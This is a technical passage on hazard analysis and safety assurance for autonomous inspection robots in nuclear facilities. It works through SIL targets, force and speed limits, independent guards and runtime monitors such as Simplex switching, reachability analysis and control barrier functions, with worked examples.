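The most detailed published nuclear trial of SACE is *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024), which considers adding artificial intelligence to an existing modified glovebox containing two robot arms. The software would use cameras on the glovebox and on the arm to find a radioactive sample, then decide how to take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. The analysts identified hazards from the real layout and parts list, but nobody built the autonomous version, so there was no running machine that could have revealed any hazards they missed. Two of the paper's six authors also helped to write SACE, so this was not an independent test of the method.

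In one hazardous scenario, the arm is carrying an object and fails to stop when its mounting frame is in the way. The impact could damage the frame and breach the glovebox's containment. The team turned this into a requirement that the arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame while it travels. In another scenario, the arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination inside the glovebox. The team therefore required the arm to check that it has the right tool before it grasps anything.

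The method derives the requirement about the frame directly from a decision the robot makes, so an assessor can trace the requirement back to that decision. But it doesn't set a safe distance in centimetres, which depends on the arm's speed, its braking and the accuracy of its cameras. Mulvana and colleagues note that this requirement could lead to further ones for the machine vision system.

The analysis produced so many possible outcomes that the team needed severity ratings to separate the serious ones from the inconvenient ones. The team concentrated on harm to people, which the glovebox limited to cuts and other wounds, indirect exposure to radiation, and direct exposure if the whole system failed. Rating outcomes by injury saved effort, but it could give a low priority to one that only damages equipment, even if somebody then has to go in and repair it.

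The team also had to narrow the work to four uses of the glovebox, because the full set of operating scenarios would have taken too long. Some of its other tasks therefore had no hazard analysis. For example, the team did not analyse passing items out of the glovebox, which they knew to be hazardous but did not consider feasible with current technology. They describe the project as about 40% complete.

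The team's most important admission is that SACE offered no way to check that the analysts had considered every relevant condition around the robot, and that they relied on peer review instead of a systematic method. A glovebox is one of the most favourable places on a nuclear site for this work, because it is sealed and the operators control its pressure, humidity and lighting. The analysts could not show that their list was complete even there, and the developer of a robot that shares its aisles with people and ladders will find it harder.

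The 2026 version of SACE suggests that a suitably qualified person review the list independently, or that the developer simulate scenarios to look for missing entries. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also relies on review for completeness, repeated by the right people during design and at fixed points after deployment, and accepts that some hazards may be found only once the system is in use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses AI agents to generate unusual scenarios. All these methods can add entries to the list, but none can show that it is complete.

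The glovebox team still found the exercise worthwhile. Describing the operating domain in detail revealed failures and conditions that had not come up in their earlier discussions. They also realised that in a significant number of cases a fixed, automated sequence could easily replace an autonomous decision, which removes the hazards of that decision. However, they expect a safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. They warn that the analysis has to begin before anyone settles on the hardware, because its results may change the design or rule the robot out.

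### How HAZOP and STPA differ

Engineers used methods such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find hazards long before robots made decisions. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each. For the example robot's brakes, the team would use "less" to identify weaker braking on the wet floor and "late" to identify braking delayed by a slow computer. Mulvana and colleagues found SACE's decision analysis similar to a HAZOP. They recommend doing it, like a HAZOP, with people from several disciplines, because each of them notices different things.

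HAZOP also works on robots in the field. Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, applied it to a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure the eyes. In the critical scenario they report, the robot fails to detect a person who enters the danger zone while it is moving between rows. The resulting requirements depend on the person's distance and training. If a trained person is at a distance, the robot only sounds an alert, but it stops and turns off the lamp if anyone is in the closest zone.

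System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and machines give each other. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or continued too long. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), HAZOP and other established methods suited simpler systems, but in complex ones hazards can also arise from interactions between components. Suppose the inspection robot stops in a doorway because a worker is ahead, and the store's fire door then closes on it. Both the robot and the door have worked as designed, so an analyst who looked only for faulty parts would miss this hazard, whereas one using STPA would ask when the command to stop is dangerous.

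The methods overlap a good deal. An analyst using SACE lists the robot's mistaken beliefs in the table from the start, while one using STPA gets to them later, when looking for the causes of a dangerous command. A careful HAZOP team might think of the fire door too. Mulvana and colleagues report no HAZOP or STPA of the same glovebox, so we can't tell from their study which method would have found more.

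### From a list of hazards to a target

The developer now needs to know how reliable each protection has to be, and hazard analysis does not provide that number. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, and point out how hard it is to agree on one. When the UK's Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be, it offered three comparisons with human drivers, and none won majority support. For a nuclear store, somebody has to decide how often a breached drum would be tolerable. Even if that target is met, the site must still reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

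Engineers commonly express the reliability of a protection as a safety integrity level (SIL), a measure from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as stopping the robot before it hits a drum, and not to the robot as a whole. Adam and colleagues note that each level allows one-tenth as many failures as the level below. The standard has two scales, and the choice between them depends on how often the safety function has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

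| Level | Up to one demand a year: chance of failure at each demand | More frequent or continuous demand: chance of a dangerous failure in each hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

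Suppose the example robot has a guard, separate from its control system, that cuts the power and applies the brakes when the robot gets too close to a drum. A demand occurs whenever the robot would otherwise have hit a drum. Assume that a demand occurs once a year, that a breached drum is tolerable once in 2,000 years, and, pessimistically, that every failure of the guard breaches a drum. The guard may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 in 10,000, which falls within SIL 3.

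Suppose the robot's navigation is worse than expected and the guard has to act once a day. If the guard still fails on 5 in 10,000 demands, it will fail about once every 2,000 days, so a drum will be breached, on average, about every five and a half years. To get back to one breach in 2,000 years, the guard would have to fail on no more than one demand in 730,000.

Daily demands also move the guard to the hourly scale. A guard that has to act only once a year can be broken for months without anyone noticing, so what matters is the chance that it works when the robot needs it. A guard that has to act every day will face a demand within a day of breaking, so accidents happen about as often as the guard breaks. One dangerous failure in 2,000 years, or about 17.5 million hours, is again SIL 3, but on the hourly scale. The guard that fails every 2,000 days does so about once in 48,000 hours, which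 is not good enough even for SIL 1. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on a certificate therefore needs to check which scale it refers to. The calculation assumes that the guard fails independently at each demand, as a sensor would if it sometimes missed a shiny drum. A switch that breaks and stays broken needs a different calculation.

Reducing the number of demands may be cheaper than buying a better guard. If better navigation software cut demands from daily to monthly, the original guard would allow a breach about once in 167 years. The target would then depend on the software, even though the guard does not. An update that doubles the number of near misses also doubles the expected number of breaches, so somebody has to keep counting demands after the robot enters service.

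The target also has to cover the whole list of hazards. If ten scenarios could each breach a drum once in 2,000 years, the store will have a breach every 200 years on average. If the operator can accept only one breach in 2,000 years from all causes, each scenario has to be held to less than a tenth of that rate, to leave a margin for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how much risk the missing scenarios add. Showing by trials that a guard meets any of these figures is a separate and harder problem.

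Harm through inaction needs its own target, because no guard can prevent the harm when the robot overlooks a corroded drum. Suppose the robot photographs every drum once a week, corrosion is visible for four weeks before a drum leaks, and the robot misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, the robot will overlook the corrosion all four times on only one in 10,000 of the drums that leak. But it photographs each drum from the same place under the same lamp every week. If glare hides the corrosion the first time, it will probably hide it every time, so the robot could miss closer to one in ten of these drums.

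## Limiting the robot's force and fitting independent guards

Once a developer has listed the hazards and set a target for each, the best first step is to see which harms the robot could be made physically unable to cause. A robot whose gears limit it to 0.3 m/s cannot hit a drum at 1 m/s, even if its neural network misclassifies the drum as an empty aisle. If such a limit would stop the robot from doing its job, the developer can fit a guard that works independently of the control system.

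In 2023, British regulators, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), examined this approach with site operators and academics, using a robotic glovebox as the example. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the exercise. The group recommended that, where the consequences could be significant, a developer should assume a probability of 1 that the AI fails. The assessment then depends on the worst the arm could do. The group's main suggestion was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm might exert. It also discussed making the arm weaker, or arranging the equipment so that the arm cannot hit the containment.

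These findings came from workshops on a mock safety case and are not formal regulatory positions. The group recognised that some controls would be hard to add to existing plant. A strong wall also deals with only one hazard. Participants asked whether a powerful arm could change the form of the material inside and so create a risk of criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. A weaker arm might reduce both risks.

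### Mass, speed, force and reach

The example robot's kinetic energy is 12.5 joules (J) at its top speed of 1 m/s and about 1.1 J at 0.3 m/s. Halving the mass halves the energy, while halving the speed cuts it to a quarter, so it is usually better to limit speed than mass.

A speed limit built into the motor and gears holds on a level floor whatever the software does, but a bug or a careless technician can change one stored in a settings file. Standards now treat such settings as part of the safety system. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. It reports new requirements for checksums, which reveal altered settings, and for protection against unauthorised changes.

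A speed limit does not limit how hard the robot can push. A robot moving at 1 cm/s has almost no kinetic energy, but strong motors could still crush a foot against a wall. The developer therefore has to limit the motors' force as well, for example with a clutch that slips above a set load.

Reach is often the easiest thing to limit. A metal stop can prevent an arm from touching the glovebox wall, and a kerb can keep a wheeled robot out of an aisle if the robot can't climb it. Tools should be limited too, because a blunt gripper and a blade can do very different damage with the same force. The inspection robot needs only cameras and a radiation detector, so it should not carry an arm just because one might be useful later.

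Stored energy is easy to overlook because nothing is moving. If the robot has a 200 watt-hour battery, it carries 720,000 J, more than 50,000 times its kinetic energy at top speed. A damaged battery can release much of that energy as fire. Springs, compressed air and raised loads store energy too. A 2 kg camera mast raised by 1 m would release about 20 J if it fell. A developer who cuts the power to make the robot safe has to check that this doesn't let the mast drop.

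### What a drum can withstand

Whether an impact of 12.5 J or 1.1 J does damage depends on the drum and on how the robot hits it. The same energy produces a larger force if the robot stops over a shorter distance. If the drum stays still and the bumper and drum wall together give by 5 mm, the average force at 1 m/s is 12.5 J divided by 0.005 m, or 2,500 newtons (N). A foam bumper that gives by 5 cm reduces it to 250 N. At 0.3 m/s, the corresponding forces are about 225 N and 23 N.

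The damage also depends on the contact area. A force that would drive a protruding bolt through thin steel may leave no mark when applied by a flat bumper. The developer therefore needs to know the thickness and condition of the drum wall, the shape of the part that hits it, and the force at which the wall dents or tears. The developer also needs to know the drum's position, since a push too weak to dent a drum might still make it fall if it is near the edge of a stack, and whether the contents could leak through a small hole or react if disturbed.

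A manufacturer's drop test may partly answer this. If a full 200 kg drum survived a drop from 1 m, it withstood about 2,000 J, some 160 times the robot's energy at top speed. But that drum would have been new and would probably have landed flat, and the corroded drums the robot is looking for are the least likely to resemble it. Unless somebody has measured how much strength corrosion removes, the developer should assume that even the 1.1 J collision could breach a badly corroded drum.

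### Limits for contact with people

Contact limits are more detailed for people than for drums. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the limits for robots that work close to people. Its second part covers complete robot installations. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) adopts that part in Europe without modification and requires national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027.

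How much force is safe depends on the part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex M of the second part gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. It has separate limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body, and transient contact, in which the person can recoil. The annex is guidance, but the main text requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the annex's limits are unchanged from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO's free sample omits the table of values, so an assessor should check any limit a supplier quotes against Annex M in the paid standard.

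The limits are meant to keep pain or injury slight, not to prevent every effect. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' research institute (IFA), says they correspond either to the point where pressure becomes painful or to the start of injury, such as swelling or a minor bruise. According to Zanella and colleagues, the pain measurements come from tests in which researchers applied slow, sustained pressure to 100 healthy adults. For impacts lasting less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force and pressure. IFA has since worked on tests with real impacts, and the results are due to inform the next revision.

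Zanella and colleagues also show how to turn a force limit into a speed limit:

1. Treat the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, with the person's soft tissue as a spring between them.
2. As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. The compression and the force are then at their greatest.
3. The kinetic energy lost by that moment is ½mv², where v is the speed of approach and m is the two masses multiplied together and divided by their sum.
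4. The spring can absorb F²/(2k) before it reaches the force limit F, where k is its stiffness. Setting the two energies equal gives a maximum speed of F/√(mk).

If the example robot hits the lower leg of a standing worker, the specification counts the worker's whole body weight, because the leg cannot recoil while the person is standing on it. With 75 kg for the worker and 25 kg for the robot, m is 18.75 kg. Using illustrative values of 200 N for the force limit and 50 N per millimetre for tissue stiffness, the maximum speed is about 0.21 m/s. The peak force would be about 290 N at 0.3 m/s and about 970 N at 1 m/s, so on these figures even the slower collision, at 1.1 J, exceeds the limit.

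The danger is greater when a leg is trapped against a drum rack, because it cannot move away and m rises to the robot's full 25 kg. With a stricter assumed limit of 100 N for trapping, the maximum speed falls to about 0.09 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for trapping but does not change the masses in the calculation, and they recommend changing both.

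The result is another conditional guarantee. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise describes guarantees for robots with contact limits built into their control software as "conditional on the contact and injury models". A protruding screw would invalidate a calculation that assumed a flat bumper. For this reason, the introduction to the ISO standard (2025) states that developers can validate only a particular application, not a robot in isolation, as safe for people to work alongside.

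The standard was also not written for a machine like the example robot. The scope published by ISO (2025) excludes the hazards of nuclear environments, ionising radiation, potentially explosive environments and robots mounted on mobile platforms. A developer can still use the contact limits, because a person can tolerate the same contact force in a nuclear store as in a factory. But the developer has to justify using them there, and a certificate of compliance would not cover the hazards specific to the store.

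### Equipment for explosive atmospheres

A speed limit chosen to prevent bruises does not stop a robot from igniting a flammable gas, which can cause a disaster. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) lists a hydrogen explosion among the possible hazards of a robot in a nuclear storage pond, where hydrogen can collect at the surface. A spark of about 0.02 millijoules can ignite a mixture of hydrogen and air, and the example robot moving at 0.3 m/s has about 50,000 times that much kinetic energy.

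Sites that handle flammable gases divide their areas into zones. In zone 0, an explosive mixture is present continuously, often or for long periods. In zone 1 it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation, and in zone 2 it is unlikely and would not last long. Each zone requires equipment certified for it, for example under the European Union's ATEX rules or the international IECEx scheme. The certificate must also cover the gas present, because hydrogen ignites much more easily than methane.

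Manufacturers commonly use one of two methods to keep electrical equipment from igniting flammable gas. An intrinsically safe circuit carries and stores too little electrical energy to ignite the gas, even with specified faults. A flameproof enclosure is strong enough to contain an explosion inside it, and it cools the escaping gas so that it cannot ignite the gas outside. Intrinsic safety suits small sensors, but drive motors usually need too much power for it.

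Protection against ignition can make collisions worse. If flameproof enclosures add 10 kg to the example robot, its energy at 1 m/s rises to 17.5 J and, with the same braking force, its stopping distance rises to 0.9 m. The certificate covers only the equipment the certifier examined, so bolting on an uncertified radiation detector could invalidate it. It would also not cover a spark from somebody else's cable that the robot had driven over.

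### Whiskers or a second sensor

For hazards that remain after these limits, Anderson and Dennis propose two kinds of protection. Their example safety case covers a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond holding spent nuclear fuel under more than 10 m of water. The robot is loosely based on a real surface vessel, and the case concentrates on collisions with the pond's structure or contents. From experience of such ponds, they estimate that a collision would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts, slightly less than people in the UK typically receive from natural sources in a year. They think the same protections would suit doses of up to 20 millisieverts.

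Method 1 is a guard made of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it operates a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The guard has no software and works without identifying what the robot has touched. Anderson and Dennis require a guard to be diverse, independent and segregated from the robot's controls, meaning that it works differently from them, does not rely on them and is physically separate. A single fault is then unlikely to disable both.

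The whiskers are crude because they can only cut the robot's power, whereas a cleverer robot might steer round the obstacle or reverse. But their simplicity lets developers predict what the guard will do and estimate how often its few parts will fail. Developers can then compare those estimates with a target such as a safety integrity level (SIL). Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that developers could use this method in 2023.

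Method 2 lets the robot take evasive action. A machine-learning image classifier checks for obstacles, as does conventional software using a second sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar. If either detects an obstacle, a rule-based controller selects how to avoid it. Engineers could check the controller's rules with model checking, an automated search through its possible states. A timer could still stop the robot if the controller took too long.

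Anderson and Dennis thought it was not yet feasible to make a safety claim for the classifier, so the claim depends on the second sensor. If that sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, the developer can't claim a lower miss rate for the pair, even if the classifier would catch most of those obstacles. Because either device can trigger the response, adding the classifier can't make the pair miss more obstacles, but its false alarms add to the sensor's.

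Method 2 was not ready for use. Anderson and Dennis thought the main obstacle was a lack of suitable languages and tools, not a lack of method. The software framework for writing and checking the rules was academic and relied on Java, while a safety-critical controller would preferably use a language and operating system designed for that purpose. Anderson and Dennis expected that Method 2 could become feasible in the medium term.

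Their safety case shows how to argue for each method, but it is weak evidence that either would work. The robot was hypothetical, and the case contains placeholders where a real project would supply documents. The paper also omits the robot's speed and the length of its whiskers. Both are essential, because a vessel that loses power keeps drifting until the water slows it.

### How far ahead a guard must act

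A contact guard works only if it triggers early enough for the robot to stop. If the robot moves at speed v and takes a time t to respond, it first travels a distance vt. It then brakes at a steady deceleration a and stops after a time v/a. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

For the example robot at top speed, this gives 0.7 m, as before. Now suppose it has whiskers that trigger 5 cm from an obstacle and apply the brakes after the same 0.2 s delay. Setting d to 0.05 m and solving for v gives a maximum speed of about 0.17 m/s. The table shows what happens at higher speeds.

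| Speed | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance | Speed at impact if the guard triggers 5 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 12.5 J | 70 cm | 1 m/s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.1 J | 10.5 cm | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.5 J | 6 cm | 0.14 m/s |
| 0.17 m/s | 0.4 J | 4.8 cm | It stops in time |

At 0.25 m/s or more, the robot covers the 5 cm before the brakes begin to act, so it hits the obstacle at full speed. The guard would stop the robot from pushing afterwards, but would not soften the first impact. Someone watching a demonstration in which the robot touches a box and stops could easily miss this.

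Three changes would allow a higher speed. A relay with no computer in the circuit might respond in 0.05 s, which would raise the maximum speed from 0.17 m/s to about 0.27 m/s. Better brakes would also help, although a wet floor that halves the braking would lower the original maximum to about 0.14 m/s. The third change is a guard that detects obstacles from further away. At 1 m/s, whiskers would have to be 70 cm long, which would be a nuisance in a narrow aisle, so a robot moving at that speed needs a guard that detects objects without touching them, such as a separate laser scanner. The scanner would need a longer range to allow for people walking towards the robot, and it would be harder to assess than a switch.

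A developer can use the same calculation to decide where to put a boundary in software. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends that developers introducing autonomy keep existing physical barriers at first, as a last line of defence. It also suggests a buffer zone in front of the barrier, where the software prevents the robot from going any further. This reduces the chance that the robot gets stuck against the barrier and somebody has to go in and free it. For the example robot, the buffer must be more than 0.7 m deep on a dry floor and 1.2 m on a wet one.

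### What the protection costs

Strict limits can leave a robot unable to do its job. At 0.17 m/s, the example robot would take nearly 20 minutes to travel 200 m of aisle, compared with just over three minutes at top speed. It might still finish its patrol overnight, but an arm too weak to turn a stiff valve cannot do that part of the job. If a person has to go in and turn the valve instead, a limit that protects the wall from the arm also exposes that person to radiation. The operator should count that exposure when comparing designs.

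Guards can also stop a robot too often. Anderson and Dennis warn that frequent triggering wears out the parts and tempts operators to ignore or disable the guard. Suppose the whiskers brush against cables ten times a day, while a real collision threatens once a year. Only about one stop in 3,650 would prevent harm, and an operator who had to walk to the robot after every false stop might well tape the switch down. The guard would then fail the next time a collision threatened, however reliable its parts were. The developer can reduce these false stops by moving the cables, improving the navigation or changing the shape of the whiskers, preferably before operators lose trust in the guard.

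Independence is easy to lose when designers try to save weight or money. Suppose the control system and the guard would each fail to stop the robot on one approach to a drum in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur on only one approach in a million. But if both systems rely on the same lidar, and it fails to detect a drum wrapped in clear plastic on one approach in 10,000, the robot will hit a drum about 100 times as often as the first calculation suggests.

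A guard that needs the robot's main battery to apply the brakes stops working when the battery goes flat, just when the control system may be failing too. Designers can avoid this by using spring-loaded brakes that need electricity to stay released, so the robot stops if it loses power. However, a stopped robot may still block the way out, so these brakes help only when stopping is safe.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* notes that radiation can damage electrical insulation, lubricants and electronics. A guard and a control computer on the same robot will receive a similar dose, so they may begin to fail at about the same time even if their circuits are separate. A simple switch and relay may last longer than the computer, but the developer needs to test the actual parts under radiation to know.

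## Checking each movement while the robot runs

A runtime monitor is software that watches the robot as it works, checks each command before it reaches the motors, and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It can act earlier and more gently than a guard that relies on whisker sensors. If the monitor reliably caught unsafe commands, a developer could let an untrusted planner drive the robot.

The developer then has to justify trusting the monitor instead of the planner. This is easier only if the monitor is much simpler than the planner and has reliable information about the robot's surroundings.

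### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks, does the robot's normal work. A safety controller, simple enough to verify, does one limited job, such as stopping the robot. A decision module checks the complex controller's next command and hands control to the safety controller if that command could cause harm. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

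The decision module must switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the safety controller can keep the system safe from then on. The module has to allow for how much the state can change before its next check.

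Suppose the example robot's decision module checks ten times a second, and the safety controller simply brakes. At top speed, the robot needs 0.7 m to stop and travels another 0.1 m between checks. If a drum is 0.75 m ahead, the robot can still stop in time. But if the module lets it continue, the drum will be 0.65 m away at the next check, too close for the robot to stop. The module must therefore switch to the safety controller whenever the drum is less than 0.8 m away.

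The module also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. If it switches back too readily, the robot may speed up towards the same drum, brake again and move down the aisle in jerks. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which avoid this by leaving the safety controller in charge until a separate condition is met. For the example robot, the condition could be that the planner has produced a route away from the drum.

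One system of this type has already saved lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and carries it out if waiting any longer would mean hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is strong evidence that automatic switching can work in service, but in one respect the system's task is easier than that of a robot's monitor. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of terrain that does not move, whereas people can walk into a robot's path.

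The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary recovery. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. The developer of an inspection robot could do something similar by recording when experienced operators brake.

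### Who checks the checker?

Hobbs and colleagues ask what should check the monitor, since a second monitor for the first would soon need a third. The usual answer is to keep the switching rule and the safety controller simple enough for engineers to verify them thoroughly. The developer can then change the planner without repeating that work. But Hobbs and colleagues still expect some confidence in the planner, and a poor planner would also depend more on the monitor.

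A verified monitor can still fail to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the guarantee no longer holds. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate processor, so they keep running if the complex controller's computer crashes. The developer can also have the monitor send a regular signal to a relay that applies the brakes if the signal stops.

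*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a backup safety controller need not be verified in advance if its output is checked at runtime. The backup must propose a complete path to safety, which a monitor checks before it lets the robot take another step. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the robot follows the last one that passed. The backup can even be a neural network. One of the paper's two case studies uses networks to keep groups of F-16s from colliding. The proof of safety holds even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands, but it depends on the monitor predicting the aircraft's motion correctly.

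Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a monitor when a simple controller can do the whole job, because a monitor costs money, needs its own evidence and adds parts that can fail. For example, a robot that follows a painted line past a row of drums may not need a monitor.

### The monitors in the nuclear regulator's research report

In March 2026, the safety consultancy Adelard completed *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which published it as D1470. The report divides monitors into three types, according to what they watch.

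An environment monitor checks that the robot is working in conditions its AI can handle. Temperature is easy to check, but a condition such as "adequate lighting" is hard, because two images with the same average brightness can differ greatly in how clearly they show a drum. The training examples may also have covered some conditions poorly, without anyone knowing which. Adelard suggests restricting the robot to conditions that a monitor can check, or changing the site to suit the robot, for instance by adding lamps. It advises against relying heavily on software meant to recognise unfamiliar images.

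A health monitor examines the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Many neural networks output a confidence value with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. When the example robot's classifier outputs 99% confidence that the aisle is empty, it may be wrong far more often than one time in a hundred.

A behaviour monitor checks the AI's output against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the robot must not cross. It is usually the easiest of the three to build from conventional software, because it doesn't have to analyse why the AI produced that output.

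Adelard also distinguishes the conditions in which a system is safe from those in which it is effective. The normal operating envelope should lie inside both sets of conditions. If a lamp fails, the example robot could crawl along the dark aisle without endangering anybody, but its photographs would be useless. On a well-lit but oily floor, it could take good photographs but be unable to stop. Adelard wants the monitors to step in when either safety or effectiveness is at risk.

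Every monitor needs a recovery strategy for when it detects a problem. Adelard thinks this will usually mean handing over to a person, because the AI is there to do something that conventional software can't. The robot at JET worked without anybody watching, so no one would have been ready to take over.

Adelard is most pessimistic about full autonomy. It thinks developers probably can't list every sequence of actions that such a system might choose, or determine which are safe. A monitor could then react only after the system had entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects fully autonomous AI to remain limited to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, for example because the robot is in an enclosed space.

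This objection is sound for monitoring a whole mission but matters less for single movements. A monitor can calculate where the robot will be in two seconds without any information about why it is driving down the aisle. Engineers have several ways to do this calculation.

### Working out everywhere the robot could go

In reachability analysis, the monitor calculates every position the robot could reach, given the uncertainty about how it moves. Suppose the example robot's response delay is between 0.2 s and 0.3 s, and its braking deceleration is between 0.5 m/s² and 1 m/s². If it brakes from top speed, it will stop between 0.7 m and 1.3 m ahead. The monitor only has to check that the first 1.3 m is clear, without predicting exactly where the robot will stop.

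A person's possible positions form a region too. In the worst case the robot takes 2.3 s to stop, and in that time a worker moving at up to 2 m/s could go 4.6 m in any direction. The two are guaranteed not to meet before the robot stops only if they start at least 5.9 m apart. The cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* follow a similar rule. A car switches to the safety controller if its region overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's region. The rule is safe if the limits are right, but a robot that stops whenever a worker is within 5.9 m will spend a lot of time stopped.

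Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from collisions to calculate which combinations of position, speed and direction make one unavoidable. It gives each combination, or state, a number that is positive if some action can still avoid the collision and negative if none can. The drawback is the amount of computation, which grows rapidly with the number of quantities needed to describe the robot. Dividing each quantity into 100 steps gives 100 million states for a robot described by four quantities and a trillion for one described by six.

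Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, considers this too slow to repeat for every new view of the surroundings. He solves many examples in advance and trains a neural network to estimate the answer for new ones. The network starts from the measured distance to the obstacle and can only subtract from it to allow for the robot's motion, so it can never mark a place inside a detected obstacle as safe. But it may subtract too little and so underestimate how much room the robot needs to stop.

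### A speed limit that tightens near obstacles

A control barrier function gives the monitor a simpler rule. Suppose the example robot is driving straight towards a wall at a speed v. The wall is a distance x away, and the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from it. The spare distance is

h = x − 0.3.

This is the barrier function. It is positive while the robot is far enough away and zero at the limit. The rule is that h may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per second, here 0.5. Since driving at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, the rule becomes

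v ≤ 0.5(x − 0.3).

At 1.3 m from the wall the robot may drive at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m from the wall at up to 0.1 m/s. If it always drives as fast as the rule allows, the spare distance halves about every 1.4 s but never reaches zero. The general version of the rule is ḣ ≥ −αh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is the chosen rate.

The monitor passes on any command that satisfies the rule and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. If the planner commands 0.3 m/s at 1.3 m from the wall, the monitor leaves the command unchanged, but at 0.5 m it reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s. Engineers call such a monitor a safety filter. It corrects the robot smoothly, whereas a Simplex switch might suddenly apply the brakes.

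The developer has to choose a rate the brakes can follow. At 0.5 per second, the robot never has to decelerate at more than 0.5 m/s², half of what its brakes can achieve on a dry floor and all they can achieve on the wet one. At 2 per second, it could drive at 1 m/s when only 0.8 m from the wall. It needs 0.7 m to stop, so it would stop 0.1 m from the wall and break the rule.

Sensing errors matter most close to the wall. If the sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 0.2 m, the monitor has to subtract 0.2 m from every reading.

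| Measured distance | Speed allowed with a perfect sensor | Speed allowed with an error of up to 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 1 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m/s | 0 |

The robot now has to stop at a measured 0.5 m, because it may already be at the limit. The developer also has to allow for the response delay, because a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.1 m before it obeys a new command.

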